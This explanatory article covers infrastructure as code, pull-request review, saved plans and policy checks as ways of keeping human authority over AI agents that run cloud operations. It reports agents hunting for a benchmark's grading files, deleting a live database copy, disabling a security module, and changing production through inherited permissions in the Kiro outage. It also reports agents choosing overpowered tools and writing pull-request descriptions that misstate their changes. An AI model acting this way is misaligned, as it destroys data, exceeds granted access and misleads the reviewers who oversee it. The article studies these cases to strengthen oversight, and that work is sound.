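# Infrastructure as code and change review as means of keeping human authority over AI-run operations

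## How infrastructure changes are written, reviewed and applied

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks, permissions and other computing resources in versioned text files, from which a tool builds them. Organisations that rent computers from cloud providers use it instead of clicking through a web console or typing commands one at a time. Because the descriptions are text, engineers can manage them like source code. They keep every past version, and they propose, debate, and accept or refuse edits before the tool changes any resources.

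AI agents, systems that take actions with tools over many steps, now write many of these edits and sometimes carry them out. The stakes differ from those of ordinary programming. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, point out that an infrastructure change can open a network path, grant a permission or start expensive machines once a tool applies it. So it matters whether people keep authority over the work, meaning the ability to understand, refuse, limit and reverse what agents do in their name. Some people think this authority is already secured by the routine of writing and reviewing changes, which engineers developed for each other long before agents arrived. Others doubt that the routine can keep working with the number of changes agents produce.

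### One change, from file to server

Terraform, a tool made by the company HashiCorp, appears in about five sixths of the infrastructure changes that Barrak and colleagues collected from the code-hosting site GitHub. HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift*, a tutorial for Terraform users, works through a case with one server and one firewall rule on Amazon's cloud. Cut down and with the names changed, the file looks like this:

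```
resource "aws_instance" "shop" {
  ami                    = "ami-0abc1234"
  instance_type          = "t2.micro"
  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.shop_firewall.id]
}

resource "aws_security_group" "shop_firewall" {
  name = "shop-firewall"

  ingress {
    protocol    = "tcp"
    from_port   = 22
    to_port     = 22
    cidr_blocks = ["203.0.113.0/24"]
  }
}
```

The first block declares a server and specifies the disk image it starts from, its size, and its firewall. The second declares that firewall, which Amazon calls a security group. Its one rule allows incoming traffic on port 22, which administrators use to log in remotely, but only from one range of addresses, such as the company's office.

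This is declarative configuration, which describes the desired state and leaves the tool to work out the steps. Terraform infers from the reference in the first block that the server depends on the firewall and creates the firewall first, so the file doesn't have to specify the order. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* contrasts this with procedural languages, which require step-by-step instructions. If an engineer runs the tool again and neither the file nor the server has changed, it makes no changes.

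Now suppose the server hosts a small web shop on port 8080. No customer can reach it, since the firewall admits only administrators. An engineer, or an agent, adds a second rule to the firewall block:

```
+  ingress {
+    protocol    = "tcp"
+    from_port   = 8080
+    to_port     = 8080
+    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
+  }
```

The last address range covers the whole internet. The author makes this edit in a separate branch of the repository, the shared store that holds the files and their history. The author then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that people can comment on and approve before anyone merges it into the shared version.

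Reviewers also need to know what the six new lines will do to the running system. The plan shows this by listing what the tool would create, alter, replace or destroy if someone applied the change. Here it lists the firewall for an update in place and ends with a count of none to add, one to change and none to destroy. HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* recommends that teams read the edit and the plan side by side and ask whether the plan achieves what the author intended. They should also ask whether to make the change now, since one that interrupts service might have to wait for a maintenance window. A reviewer of the web shop's change might object that the port should be open only to a machine that filters traffic first, and refuse the change until the author narrows the range.

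Few teams keep running these commands from their own laptops. A plan needs passwords and keys, and putting them on everyone's computer is tedious and a security risk. Teams therefore set up a pipeline, an automated sequence that tests, checks and applies merged changes. Many pipelines also compute a plan for each pull request and post it there for reviewers.

Once a reviewer approves the pull request and someone merges it, the pipeline computes the plan again from the merged files and the current infrastructure. Applying the plan means carrying it out on the real infrastructure. HashiCorp advises teams to check this final plan too, because it may differ from the one they approved. Another change may have merged first, or someone may have altered the infrastructure by hand.

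When HashiCorp launched Terraform in 2014, it promised users that they would "know exactly what Terraform will do". That holds only if the user saves the plan and applies the saved copy. Otherwise, Terraform prints a note that it cannot guarantee to take exactly the listed actions, and approval of the plan covers a later apply only as far as the two plans agree. Each team decides whether a person reviews the plan again before it is applied. HashiCorp's manual for its hosted service describes a run that waits for someone to confirm the apply. It also describes a setting that applies error-free plans automatically, which normally makes the merge the last human decision. Some plans are exempt from automatic apply, such as those started by users who lack permission to apply them.

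### The state file and drift

An engineer can also open port 8080 by hand in a few seconds, and HashiCorp's tutorial has its readers do so with three commands. The first creates a new firewall group, the second gives it a rule for port 8080, and the third attaches it to the server. All three succeed, but the third replaces the server's list of firewall groups instead of adding to it, so the rule for port 22 no longer applies and administrators can't log in. No colleague saw the commands before they ran, and the description in the repository no longer matches the server.

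Engineers call this drift, meaning that the real infrastructure differs from what the files describe. To detect drift, Terraform relies on the state file, a separate record of what it has built. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains why Terraform needs this file. The file's main purpose is to link each name in the configuration to a real object, so that the block called "shop" corresponds to one particular server with its own identification number at Amazon. Early prototypes of Terraform used labels attached to the objects instead, but not every resource accepts labels.

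Terraform also needs the state file to handle deletions. If an author removes the server's block from the configuration, the state file still records the server, so the plan can list it for destruction. The state file also records the dependencies between resources, which Terraform needs to destroy them in a workable order. Teams usually keep the state file in a shared location with a lock on it, so that two people, or two agents, cannot run Terraform on the same resources at once.

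To compute a plan, Terraform queries the cloud provider for the current condition of every resource in the state file and updates its record. It then compares the record with the configuration and lists the actions that would make the real system match the files. After the manual change in the tutorial, the comparison shows that one firewall group is missing from the server and that a group not in the files has replaced it. An ordinary apply would try to undo the manual change. The tutorial instead adds the new firewall group to the files, so the next apply keeps it and restores the administrators' access.

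Drift detection can miss changes. Querying each resource takes hundreds of milliseconds, and providers cap the number of requests, so organisations with very large systems often skip the first step and rely on the stored record. Their plans can then miss changes made since the last full check. HashiCorp also warns that Terraform cannot detect drift in anything it does not manage, such as software that someone installed inside a server. Terraform detected the tutorial's hand-made firewall group only because someone had attached it to a server recorded in the state file. It would not have detected a second server started by hand with no connection to the first.

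### GitOps

Terraform compares the files with the live system only when a person or a pipeline runs it. In a variant called GitOps, software makes the comparison continuously and corrects the live system whenever it differs from the repository's description. The name combines "operations" with Git, the version-control program in which most teams keep their files. RedMonk's *Oh Hai GitOps. What is GitOps?* (2017) reports that the company Weaveworks had begun using the word for "operations by pull request". Weaveworks kept a description of its entire system in one repository and changed it only through pull requests. Programs alerted staff when the live system differed from the description, and staff could use the repository's history to see past changes and return to an earlier version.

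OpenGitOps, a standards project whose founding members include Amazon, Red Hat and Weaveworks, later reduced the practice to four principles. The description of the system must be declarative. Its storage must preserve a complete and unalterable version history. Software must fetch the description automatically, and must continuously observe the actual system and attempt to bring it into line. (The standard calls these programs "software agents", but they are simple control loops and the term predates the current AI use.)

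The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has adopted much of this in its security guidance. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024) tells organisations never to change running systems by hand, and instead to edit the files and trigger a new release. If the live system deviates from the files, administrators can have the software restore it automatically or notify someone to repair it. Automatic restoration makes the decision to merge especially important, because a merged change takes effect without anyone confirming an apply. It also reverses any change that bypasses the repository at the next comparison, even a sensible emergency repair.

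### Where the practice came from

The idea of describing a system's desired state predates the cloud. Burgess, in *Cfengine some facts*, dates his tool CFEngine to 1993 at Oslo University, where its purpose was to "document desired state, rather than change algorithms". CFEngine and its successors, such as Puppet and Chef, mostly configured machines that already existed. In 2014, Terraform extended the approach to creating machines, networks and accounts across several providers. The term GitOps followed in 2017. Barrak and colleagues examined 349,156 infrastructure pull requests on GitHub and found that AI agents accounted for fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 and for 8,057 in May 2026, between a fifth and a quarter of that month's total. They identified agents by accounts, signatures and traces in the commits (the saved edits that make up a pull request), so agents that left no trace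 were counted as human and the true share is probably higher. The figures cover only GitHub and may not reflect what companies do in private repositories.

### The argument in five premises

Nobody designed pull requests to restrain AI. The case for using them that way rests on five premises:

1. Every change passes through the reviewed text. An agent that can also type commands straight into the cloud account, as the tutorial's readers did, can avoid the review altogether.
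2. People can understand the change. The edit and its plan together give a competent reviewer a true picture of what will happen to the running system.
3. People can withhold their approval, and sometimes do. An agent cannot merge or apply its own work over a refusal.
4. The harm from a bad change is limited and reversible. A fault reaches a small part of the system before it reaches the rest, and people can return the system to an earlier condition.
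5. The record shows who did what. Afterwards anyone with access can find out who proposed, approved and applied a change, and for what reason.

If all five conditions hold, people keep authority over the result even when an agent writes every line of the configuration. Much of the argument's appeal is that it does not depend on the agent being trustworthy, because changes from a careless agent, or one that pursues its own aims, are subject to the same checks as changes from a careful one. It does depend heavily on the surrounding organisation, where people have to build those checks and read the changes.

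HashiCorp made the fullest case for extending the routine to agents in guidance it issued in 2026. The company sells the platform it recommends, HCP Terraform, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. It argues that engineers built infrastructure review for human authors working at human speed, with reviewers who judged changes by eye and largely trusted whoever wrote them. An agent runs a loop of planning, acting, observing and retrying at any hour of the day. Writing configuration used to take days and now takes seconds, so the bottleneck has moved to verification and approval. HashiCorp's rule is that an agent can propose changes but should not decide on them.

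The company proposes five layers of control to enforce that rule:

- Provenance: the agent builds from modules, reusable pieces of configuration that the organisation has already tested and approved.
- Policy: machine-checked rules, known as policy as code, examine each plan before the apply. A violation of a mandatory rule stops the run, while an advisory rule only produces a warning.
- Identity: the agent works under its own account, limited to one project, and each run receives short-lived credentials that expire with it.
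- Isolation: each agent gets one workspace with its own state file, so that a mistake cannot spread into another project.
- Audit: the platform keeps every plan, policy result, approval and apply.

The agent may test its own work freely, but HashiCorp does not count this as a control, because an agent can reason its way to a wrong change that passes all its own checks. The independent gate consists of the policy rules, any external checks and a human approval. HashiCorp also says that engineers should not have to "babysit every run", and it expects organisations to widen an agent's autonomy over time. The guidance therefore still has a person approve the merge, but software does much of the checking. InfoQ's *HCP Terraform Positions Itself as the Control Plane for AI-Driven Infrastructure* describes this as a shift away from governance that depends heavily on human judgment.

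Other suppliers take similar positions. InfoQ notes that Pulumi, a competitor of HashiCorp, has an agent that works within the permissions of the user who started it and opens pull requests for people to review. Red Hat, which sells GitOps software, argues that even when an agent does the work, regulated organisations must be able to show who initiated each change, whether that person held the right privileges, and whether anyone had reviewed and approved those privileges before the change went live. In a forecast on its blog, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026), an industry body for open-source infrastructure software, expects less human review. Agents would provision, repair and roll back systems almost autonomously within fixed limits, and most changes would never reach a person. People would still review high-risk, complex or financial decisions, but an agent would prepare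 the reviewer's file and attach a risk score and a recommendation.

### The objection from review volume

In his February 2026 essay *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher observes that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, so a team's reviewers could in principle keep up with its authors. Agents have reversed this. When work arrives faster than people can process it, he argues, the backlog grows until the system fails, and making room for a longer queue does not help. If agents open thirty pull requests a day and a team can properly examine twenty, the backlog grows by ten a day. Ronacher's own example is the open-source project OpenClaw, which had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote. Many such requests go stale before anyone reviews them. The problem is worse for infrastructure, because a plan is accurate only for the state of the system when the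 tool computed it.

Ronacher considers two responses. A project can limit incoming changes, as the maintainers of the coding tool Pi do by automatically closing pull requests from people they do not yet trust. Or it can give in and let machines review what machines write. Whatever reaches a person has then already passed the most critical review the best available machine can give, and the work is left "for humans to rubber stamp in the morning". Ronacher does not think this is enough, because he believes machines cannot carry responsibility, and as long as people carry it, they need to understand what they ship. He does not know how they will manage this, but he expects society to insist that they find a way. The essay concerns software in general, and its evidence is a handful of projects and private conversations.

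The objection challenges the premises that people can understand each change and that they can and do withhold approval. A reviewer can read a single change like the firewall edit above in a minute, but may not have time to read all of them. Agents' pull requests are also longer, at about four times the length of human ones in the data of Barrak and colleagues. Reviewers who have not had time to understand a change have no grounds for refusing it, so they tend not to refuse.

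The remaining premises can hold even if nobody reads the changes. Every change may still go through a pull request, reach the system in stages and leave a complete record. But the limits on harm then have to stop the errors that reviewers no longer catch, and restoring last week's file does not bring back the data in a database that the change deleted. The record will correctly show who approved the change, whether or not that person read it.

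## Making the reviewed path the only path to production

The first premise, that every change passes through the reviewed text, no longer holds once an agent has an administrator's key to the cloud account. Terraform, the command line and the provider's website all call the same programming interface, where the provider checks whether the caller has permission but not whether anyone approved a pull request. To make review binding, an organisation therefore has to set its permissions so that changes can reach production, meaning the systems that serve real users, only through the reviewed path.

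### Why agents get direct access

Direct access is convenient, and early agents often did better with it. For *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues built four prototype agents to manage rented servers on Microsoft's Azure cloud. One wrote Python programs with Azure's software development kit, one typed commands, one wrote Terraform files, and one clicked through the web portal. The first three used a GPT-4-based model tuned for Azure, and the portal agent used GPT-4o.

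The agents had to create servers (one alone, three on a shared network, three behind a load balancer), change existing servers, and look up facts such as a server's public address. The researchers varied the prompts and counted any creation run of more than 100 steps as a failure. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Agent's interface | Creating | Changing | Monitoring |
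|---|---|---|---|
| Development kit | 67% (4.5) | 67% (2.0) | 80% (1.25) |
| Command line | 100% (1.6) | 67% (3.0) | 80% (1.0) |
| Terraform | 100% (2.0) | 33% (5.0) | 40% (2.5) |
| Web portal | 33% (46.0) | 67% (20.0) | 100% (2.75) |

Creating servers was quickest from the command line, because one command was often enough. The development kit suits larger programs written in a familiar language. The agent using the portal got lost in long sequences of clicks but did best at monitoring, because the portal draws the links between resources and shows some health information that the other interfaces lack.

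The Terraform agent matched the command-line agent at creating servers but generally did badly at other tasks. Its state file was too long for the model to take in, and Terraform records which resources exist but little about how they are running. However, it beat the other agents at converting a standard server to a "spot" server, a cheaper kind that the provider can reclaim. On Azure, this change requires destroying the server and building a new one. The Terraform agent edited one attribute and let Terraform carry out the steps, while the other agents failed when they tried to save an image of the old server.

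Yang and colleagues propose that agents combine the interfaces and pick the best one for each task. That is harmless for monitoring, because an agent that only looks at the system makes no changes to review. But an agent that makes changes outside Terraform can bypass review, and the evidence against using Terraform for changes consists of three update tasks and the short memory of GPT-4-era models.

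Newer agents do much better with direct access, so it is more tempting to grant. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 combinations of model and agent software full administrator rights on test systems for 12 repair and deployment tasks, with no human intervention. The best combination, Anthropic's Fable 5 in Claude Code, completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. Across all combinations, the systems passed 91.5% of the checks that they worked afterwards, but only 80.9% of the checks that the repair would last. Some agents had fixed the running system without updating its saved configuration, so a restart could undo the repair.

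An AI judge also searched the agents' logs and flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. In most of these, the agent was looking for the benchmark's grading files. Three were destructive, including one that deleted a live copy of a database's contents, and two switched off a security module across a seven-machine cluster because one of its profiles was in the way. The judge searched the logs after the runs, so it could not have stopped any of these commands.

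### Who holds the keys

The usual way to prevent an agent from changing production directly is to give it very few permissions. It can read the configuration and the state of the live system, and it can open pull requests. Only the pipeline holds credentials that can apply a change, and it applies only merged files.

Read access still needs limits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that can read passwords for configuration work and open pull requests in outside repositories to contribute to shared projects. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they let the agent publish a password. The proposed design blocks that sequence and treats triggering a deployment as a separate, guarded step.

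The pipeline needs protection too, because its instructions usually sit in a repository that agents can edit. An agent that rewrites them could make the pipeline apply an unapproved file or print its credentials. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), a study of agents' pull requests, recommends stricter rules for the files that hold these instructions, including approval by at least one person who did not write the change. Jobs that compute plans for unmerged pull requests should hold read-only keys, since unreviewed text determines what those jobs run. Few pipelines are this strict. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows, GitHub's version of pipelines, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

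Many agents receive a long-lived key that works for anyone who has a copy. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes these keys as the worst kind of credential, partly because they give too much access and partly because the agent can be persuaded to bypass the controls that protect them. It proposes instead a key that is locked in hardware and valid for one service, along with a statement, signed by a person, of what the agent may do. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform for running agents that gives each one its own cryptographic identity at start-up. The platform keeps passwords in separate compartments with the tools that need them, so the model never sees the passwords. A leaked key does less damage if it expires within the hour, and investigators can tell which agent used a key if it belongs to only one.

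Some designers want to set an agent's permissions separately for each task. Companies normally grant permissions by role, because redoing an employee's access for every assignment would take too long. But an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when someone assigns it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent, however capable, cannot misuse a credential that nobody issued. The method relies on the software reading the task correctly, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may request broader permissions than the task requires. It also recommends measuring how often such systems refuse legitimate work and how much delay and effort they impose on users.

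### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had a 13-hour outage involving its own coding agent, Kiro. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, published by The Decoder, summarises the Financial Times report that broke the story in February 2026. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a customer-facing system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally require.

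Amazon responded with a public statement that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts.

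The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

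The newspaper and Amazon disagree about the December outage, but both describe a route to production that bypassed review. In the newspaper's account, an agent inherited an engineer's permissions and changed production without a second person's approval. In Amazon's account, an engineer's role had permissions it should not have had, so anyone using the role could have done the same. Kiro's default request for authorisation does not close this route, because the engineer who started the agent is the one who answers it.

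Amazon is right that an overly broad role is dangerous with any tool, and it said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI. Still, an agent may be more likely than a person to use the excess permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that such permissions survive in organisations because the people who hold them hardly ever use them. Agents are less restrained, and in tests across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent get wider access only through explicit authorisation, and never by inheriting it from broader permissions set at deployment.

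Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack pointed out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

### Finding drift and writing it into the files

People can bypass the files as easily as agents can. An organisation can block edits in the web console by giving its staff read-only accounts. Otherwise, it has to catch the edits afterwards as drift. This produces many alerts, because a changed label counts as drift just as an opened port does, and operators who receive too many alerts begin to miss the important ones. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, presents tfdrift, a tool that sorts drift into four grades of severity. In a test on more than 150 Terraform workspaces, filtering by severity removed 73% of the alerts and kept 94% of the security-relevant changes. Losing the other 6% is serious, because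 a single unnoticed permission may let someone avoid the pipeline from then on.

Agents can investigate drift, but faulty tools mislead them. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) made monitoring tools return empty results without an error message. An ordinary agent then completed 27.3% of its diagnostic tasks. The researchers' own system, which waits until two different tools have checked the same property before reaching a conclusion, completed 50%. They used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and stronger models may do better, but an agent that fails half its tasks cannot be the only safeguard against drift.

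Once someone finds drift, they have to undo the change or write it into the files, which engineers call reconciliation. Much drift is well meant. For *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025), Yang, Guan and colleagues interviewed a major cloud provider and found that engineers bypass the files to repair outages, test performance settings and add logging. Someone then has to copy these changes into the files before the next apply reverses them.

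Their system, NSync, has an AI agent do the copying. It starts from the cloud provider's audit log, which records changes made through any interface, so it can also find resources that Terraform does not manage. A language model labels each logged call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. NSync then drops changes that did not last, such as a server that someone started and soon removed. The agent edits the Terraform files to match the remaining changes, compares its draft with the live system through a read-only tool, and checks for unnecessary edits. It never applies the draft as a test, because that would alter the real infrastructure. NSync uses notes from successful runs to help with later ones.

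The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases in five public Terraform projects. In 127 cases, the change had already been reversed, so there was no drift left to write into the code. With three attempts at each case, NSync succeeded at least once in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using ordinary file and command tools. With one attempt, the rates were 80% and 49%. The one-attempt rate is the better guide for a team that lets the agent run unattended.

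NSync succeeds when the files match the live system, whether or not anyone wanted the change. It assumes that every lasting change belongs in the files, and leaves separating wanted from unwanted drift to future work. Suppose an intruder, or an agent with a stray key, opens the web shop's port 22 to the whole internet. As long as the files contain the old rule, the next apply closes the port. But if NSync writes the open port into the files, the pipeline will reopen it whenever someone closes it by hand. NSync's scenarios include an Amazon maintenance script that exempts a chosen user from every rule denying access to a storage bucket. If an attacker ran that script, copying the change into the files would make the exemption approved configuration. The ordinary agent sometimes failed the test because it tried to apply the old files and undo the change, which would be the right response to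 an unauthorised change.

Sending the agent's edits through a pull request helps only if reviewers know what to look for. A correct reconciliation alters nothing in the live system, so its plan is nearly empty and looks harmless. Reviewers must ask who made the original change and with what authority. A provider's audit log can help answer this, but NSync's designers treat user account information as noise. A safer tool would name the person or agent responsible at the top of the pull request, link to the incident that justified the change, and propose a reversal if it found no justification.

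Reconciliation also comes too late to prevent clashes between agents that act directly. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent deleting a server while another replaces it. If the second agent removes the old server first, the first agent's deletion fails, and the first agent keeps retrying until it destroys the replacement. The researchers are building CloudWeaver, a layer that intercepts each call before it reaches the provider and holds back those that conflict. This would prevent such clashes, but an unapproved change that conflicts with nothing could still go through.

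### Emergency access

Sometimes the pipeline is down, or a repair cannot wait for a reviewer. Organisations therefore keep an emergency "break-glass" route to production. In a careful setup, a named person gets a key that expires after a short time, and colleagues get an alert when that person uses it. Afterwards the team reviews every command and either adds the repair to the infrastructure files or undoes it.

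An organisation can restrict access to production so tightly that its engineers struggle to fix an outage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes two failures of the company's network, which carries traffic for many other firms' websites. The first, on 18 November 2025, lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and the second, on 5 December, affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare secures its own systems with its own products, so a network-wide outage could cut engineers off from the tools they needed to end it. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. The company has since built backup routes for 18 key services and rehearsed their use with more than 200 staff. These routes can shorten an outage, but someone has to guard each one because it is another way into production.

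Agents do not need their own emergency keys. An agent with read access can diagnose the fault and draft the repair, and the engineer on call can check the commands and run them. This takes longer than letting the agent act and can prolong an outage. But the destructive shortcuts that Gao and colleagues recorded happened during this kind of work, when an agent was trying to restore a broken system.

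The greater danger is that exceptions become routine. Yang and colleagues collected reasons for bypassing the files in their work on NSync, and only outage repair is an emergency. Engineers who tune performance bypass the files because writing and deploying code for every trial is tedious. Review can also be slow. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* reports that agents' changes to pipeline files stalled integration for roughly 16 to 50 hours. A team that waits two days for a small edit will ask for a standing exemption, and a manager with a deadline may well grant it. Organisations can relieve some of this pressure by letting engineers and agents experiment freely in test environments with no customer data or production keys. They can also give every exemption an end date, so that someone must justify it again to extend it.

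## Making a proposed change readable

When every change has to pass through a pull request, reviewers can see it, but the second premise requires that they can also understand it. That depends on what they read. An agent's proposal usually gives them the text edit, the plan, and the agent's own explanation in the pull request's title and description.

The explanation is the easiest part to read and the least reliable, because the agent can write anything there, while Terraform computes the plan from the files and the live system. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents, covering software of all kinds. It found a clear mismatch in 406, or 1.7%, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. In a hand-checked sample, the study's scoring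 formula missed almost half of the real mismatches, and a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms.

The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes that the code did not contain, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. Omissions are probably worse for infrastructure, because a reviewer who can't find a promised change will ask about it but is unlikely to look for a deletion that the description doesn't mention.

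### A one-line edit that destroys a database

Suppose the web shop keeps its orders in a database on Amazon's cloud. An auditor wants the storage encrypted, and an agent adds one line:

```
 resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
   engine            = "postgres"
   instance_class    = "db.t3.medium"
+  storage_encrypted = true
 }
```

The agent's explanation reads "Turn on encryption for the orders database". It matches the edit, and both look like an improvement. The plan, shortened, looks like this:

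```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ endpoint          = "orders.example:5432" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true  # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol `-/+` means that Terraform would destroy the existing object and create a new one. The new database would have the right name and size and encrypted storage, but it would not contain any of the orders. Terraform works with Amazon through a plug-in called a provider, which marks some settings as impossible to change on an existing object. Encryption is one of these settings, so Terraform can only encrypt the storage by creating a new database.

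In the HashiCorp forum thread *Terraform attempts to destroy existing aws_db_instance when trying to add storage_encrypted*, a user's database survived because its block contained the setting `prevent_destroy`, which makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the resource. The error message listed two options, switching the setting off or narrowing the plan to other resources. An agent that retries until the plan succeeds might well switch it off, so reviewers should treat the removal of `prevent_destroy` as a step towards destroying the resource. An agent can also remove the protection by deleting the whole block, because the setting is inside it.

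Another forum user, gajalakshmi2901, reported in *Terraform destroys everytime when I apply some changes to Aurora instance* losing an entire database after changes as small as a new machine type and an extra read-only copy. The person who replied asked for the full plan, since many things can cause Terraform to replace a resource. One cause is a failed creation. HashiCorp's *Forcing Re-creation of Resources* explains that Terraform marks a half-built object as "tainted" and then plans to replace it, even if nobody edits the file. Another cause is renaming. If an agent renames a resource while tidying up the files, Terraform plans to destroy the old resource and create a new one, unless the agent adds a block that links the two names.

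Reviewers can catch most of these cases by reading the plan in a fixed order. *How to Review AI-Generated Terraform Code*, by Scalr, which sells a platform for running Terraform, recommends starting with the account, region and environment that the change targets, since an agent can write a correct change for the wrong one. The reviewer then checks changes to outside dependencies, because Terraform may run downloaded code while it computes a plan. In the plan itself, the reviewer reads every deletion and replacement first and stops if the description omits one. The reviewer then reads scripts and calls to outside systems, followed by values that other projects depend on, and finally drift that the change would undo or make permanent. Scalr advises against relying on a generated summary of a long plan, because the summary may omit the one attribute that makes a replacement dangerous.

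### What the plan leaves out

A reviewer who read the plan would have saved the orders database. But a plan leaves several things out, so a change that looks harmless in the plan can still do damage.

A plan cannot show values that do not exist until the change is applied. For example, Amazon assigns a new database's address when it creates the database, so the plan shows only "known after apply" for that address. If a firewall rule depends on the address, a reviewer can check where the value will come from but not what it will be.

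Imported modules are another gap. A file imports a module by naming its source and version, so a one-line version change may affect dozens of resources. The plan lists those resources but does not show the module's code or what its scripts do when they run. Terraform can also call outside systems without changing any resource, and a count of resources to add, change and destroy does not include those calls.

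Permission changes are hard to judge even when the plan prints them in full. A wildcard (*) in place of one storage bucket's name can give a program access to every bucket in the account. The plan does not show how far that access reaches, which depends on who can use the program's role and what other policies apply. Scalr warns that a wildcard is the quickest way for an agent to get past a permission error, so how often agents broaden permissions matters for review.

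Plans also omit load and cost. HashiCorp's *Manage AWS RDS instances*, a tutorial on Amazon's database service, has readers enlarge a database's storage from 5 to 10 gigabytes. This can slow the database, and changing its software version requires a restart. Amazon by default postpones such changes to the next maintenance window, so Terraform may report success before the change is made. The slowdown or restart then comes when nobody is watching for it. The plan also shows the new machine type but not its price.

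Li and colleagues note that a plan does not account for changes that other workflows are making at the same time. Even if nothing else changes, the result can differ from the plan because, as Abuzakuk and colleagues point out, faults in a provider's interface sometimes produce resources with missing or wrong settings and no error message. Someone therefore also has to check the live system after the plan is applied.

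### Approving the plan that will run

Reading a plan protects the database only if Terraform then applies that saved plan instead of computing a new one. According to *Command*, HashiCorp's manual page for `apply`, Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation, so approval has to come after the plan is saved and before it is applied.

The same files can produce a different plan later, even if nobody edits the repository. Suppose a reviewer approves a plan on Monday that only adds a firewall rule. The files import a database module and allow any recent version of it, and the module's maintainers publish a new version overnight. On Tuesday the pipeline downloads that version and computes a new plan, which also replaces the orders database. If Monday's approval lets the pipeline apply whatever the files produce, the pipeline destroys the database although no reviewer saw that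 change. If it can apply only Monday's saved plan, it just adds the firewall rule. For this reason, Scalr recommends attaching approval to a specific saved plan or run rather than to the branch.

The plan that reviewers see in a pull request is normally a preview, which HashiCorp calls a speculative plan. Since nobody can apply it, the pipeline needs to save a second plan after the merge. Having a person approve both is safe but slow. A team could instead have the pipeline compare the two plans and request approval again only when their actions or values differ.

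Saved plans go out of date. Terraform will not apply one if the state file has changed since the plan was made. This is safe but inconvenient on a busy system, where each apply makes the other waiting plans unusable. Splitting the system among several state files reduces the problem. But a change made by hand does not alter the state file, so Terraform may apply a saved plan to a system that no longer matches it. Short expiry times make this less likely. Saved plans can also contain passwords in plain text, so the pipeline should store them where few people and no unrelated agents can open them.

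### Rules that test the plan

Policy as code relies on programs that search for details a tired reviewer can overlook, such as "1 to destroy", and find them every time. Open Policy Agent, a widely used example, reads data in a standard format, tests it against rules written in a language called Rego, and returns a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it runs separately from the system requesting the decision, so one set of rules can serve many tools.

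The check begins after the pipeline has saved the plan. Terraform converts the plan to JSON, a text format that programs can read, and HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* describes its main part, a list with one entry for each resource. The entry for the orders database would include this:

```
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.orders",
  "type":    "aws_db_instance",
  "change":  { "actions": ["delete", "create"] }
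}
```

Next, the policy program goes through the entries and tests each one. A rule that blocks the destruction of stateful resources, meaning those that hold data, could look like this in pseudocode:

```
stateful_types = [database, disk, storage_bucket, message_queue]

for each resource in plan.resource_changes:
    if resource.type is in stateful_types
    and resource.change.actions contains "delete":
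        block("This plan would destroy " + resource.address)
```

The plan records a replacement as a deletion and a creation, so the rule catches the encryption edit as well as an outright deletion. It would not catch a change that deletes rows inside the database, because Terraform does not manage the rows.

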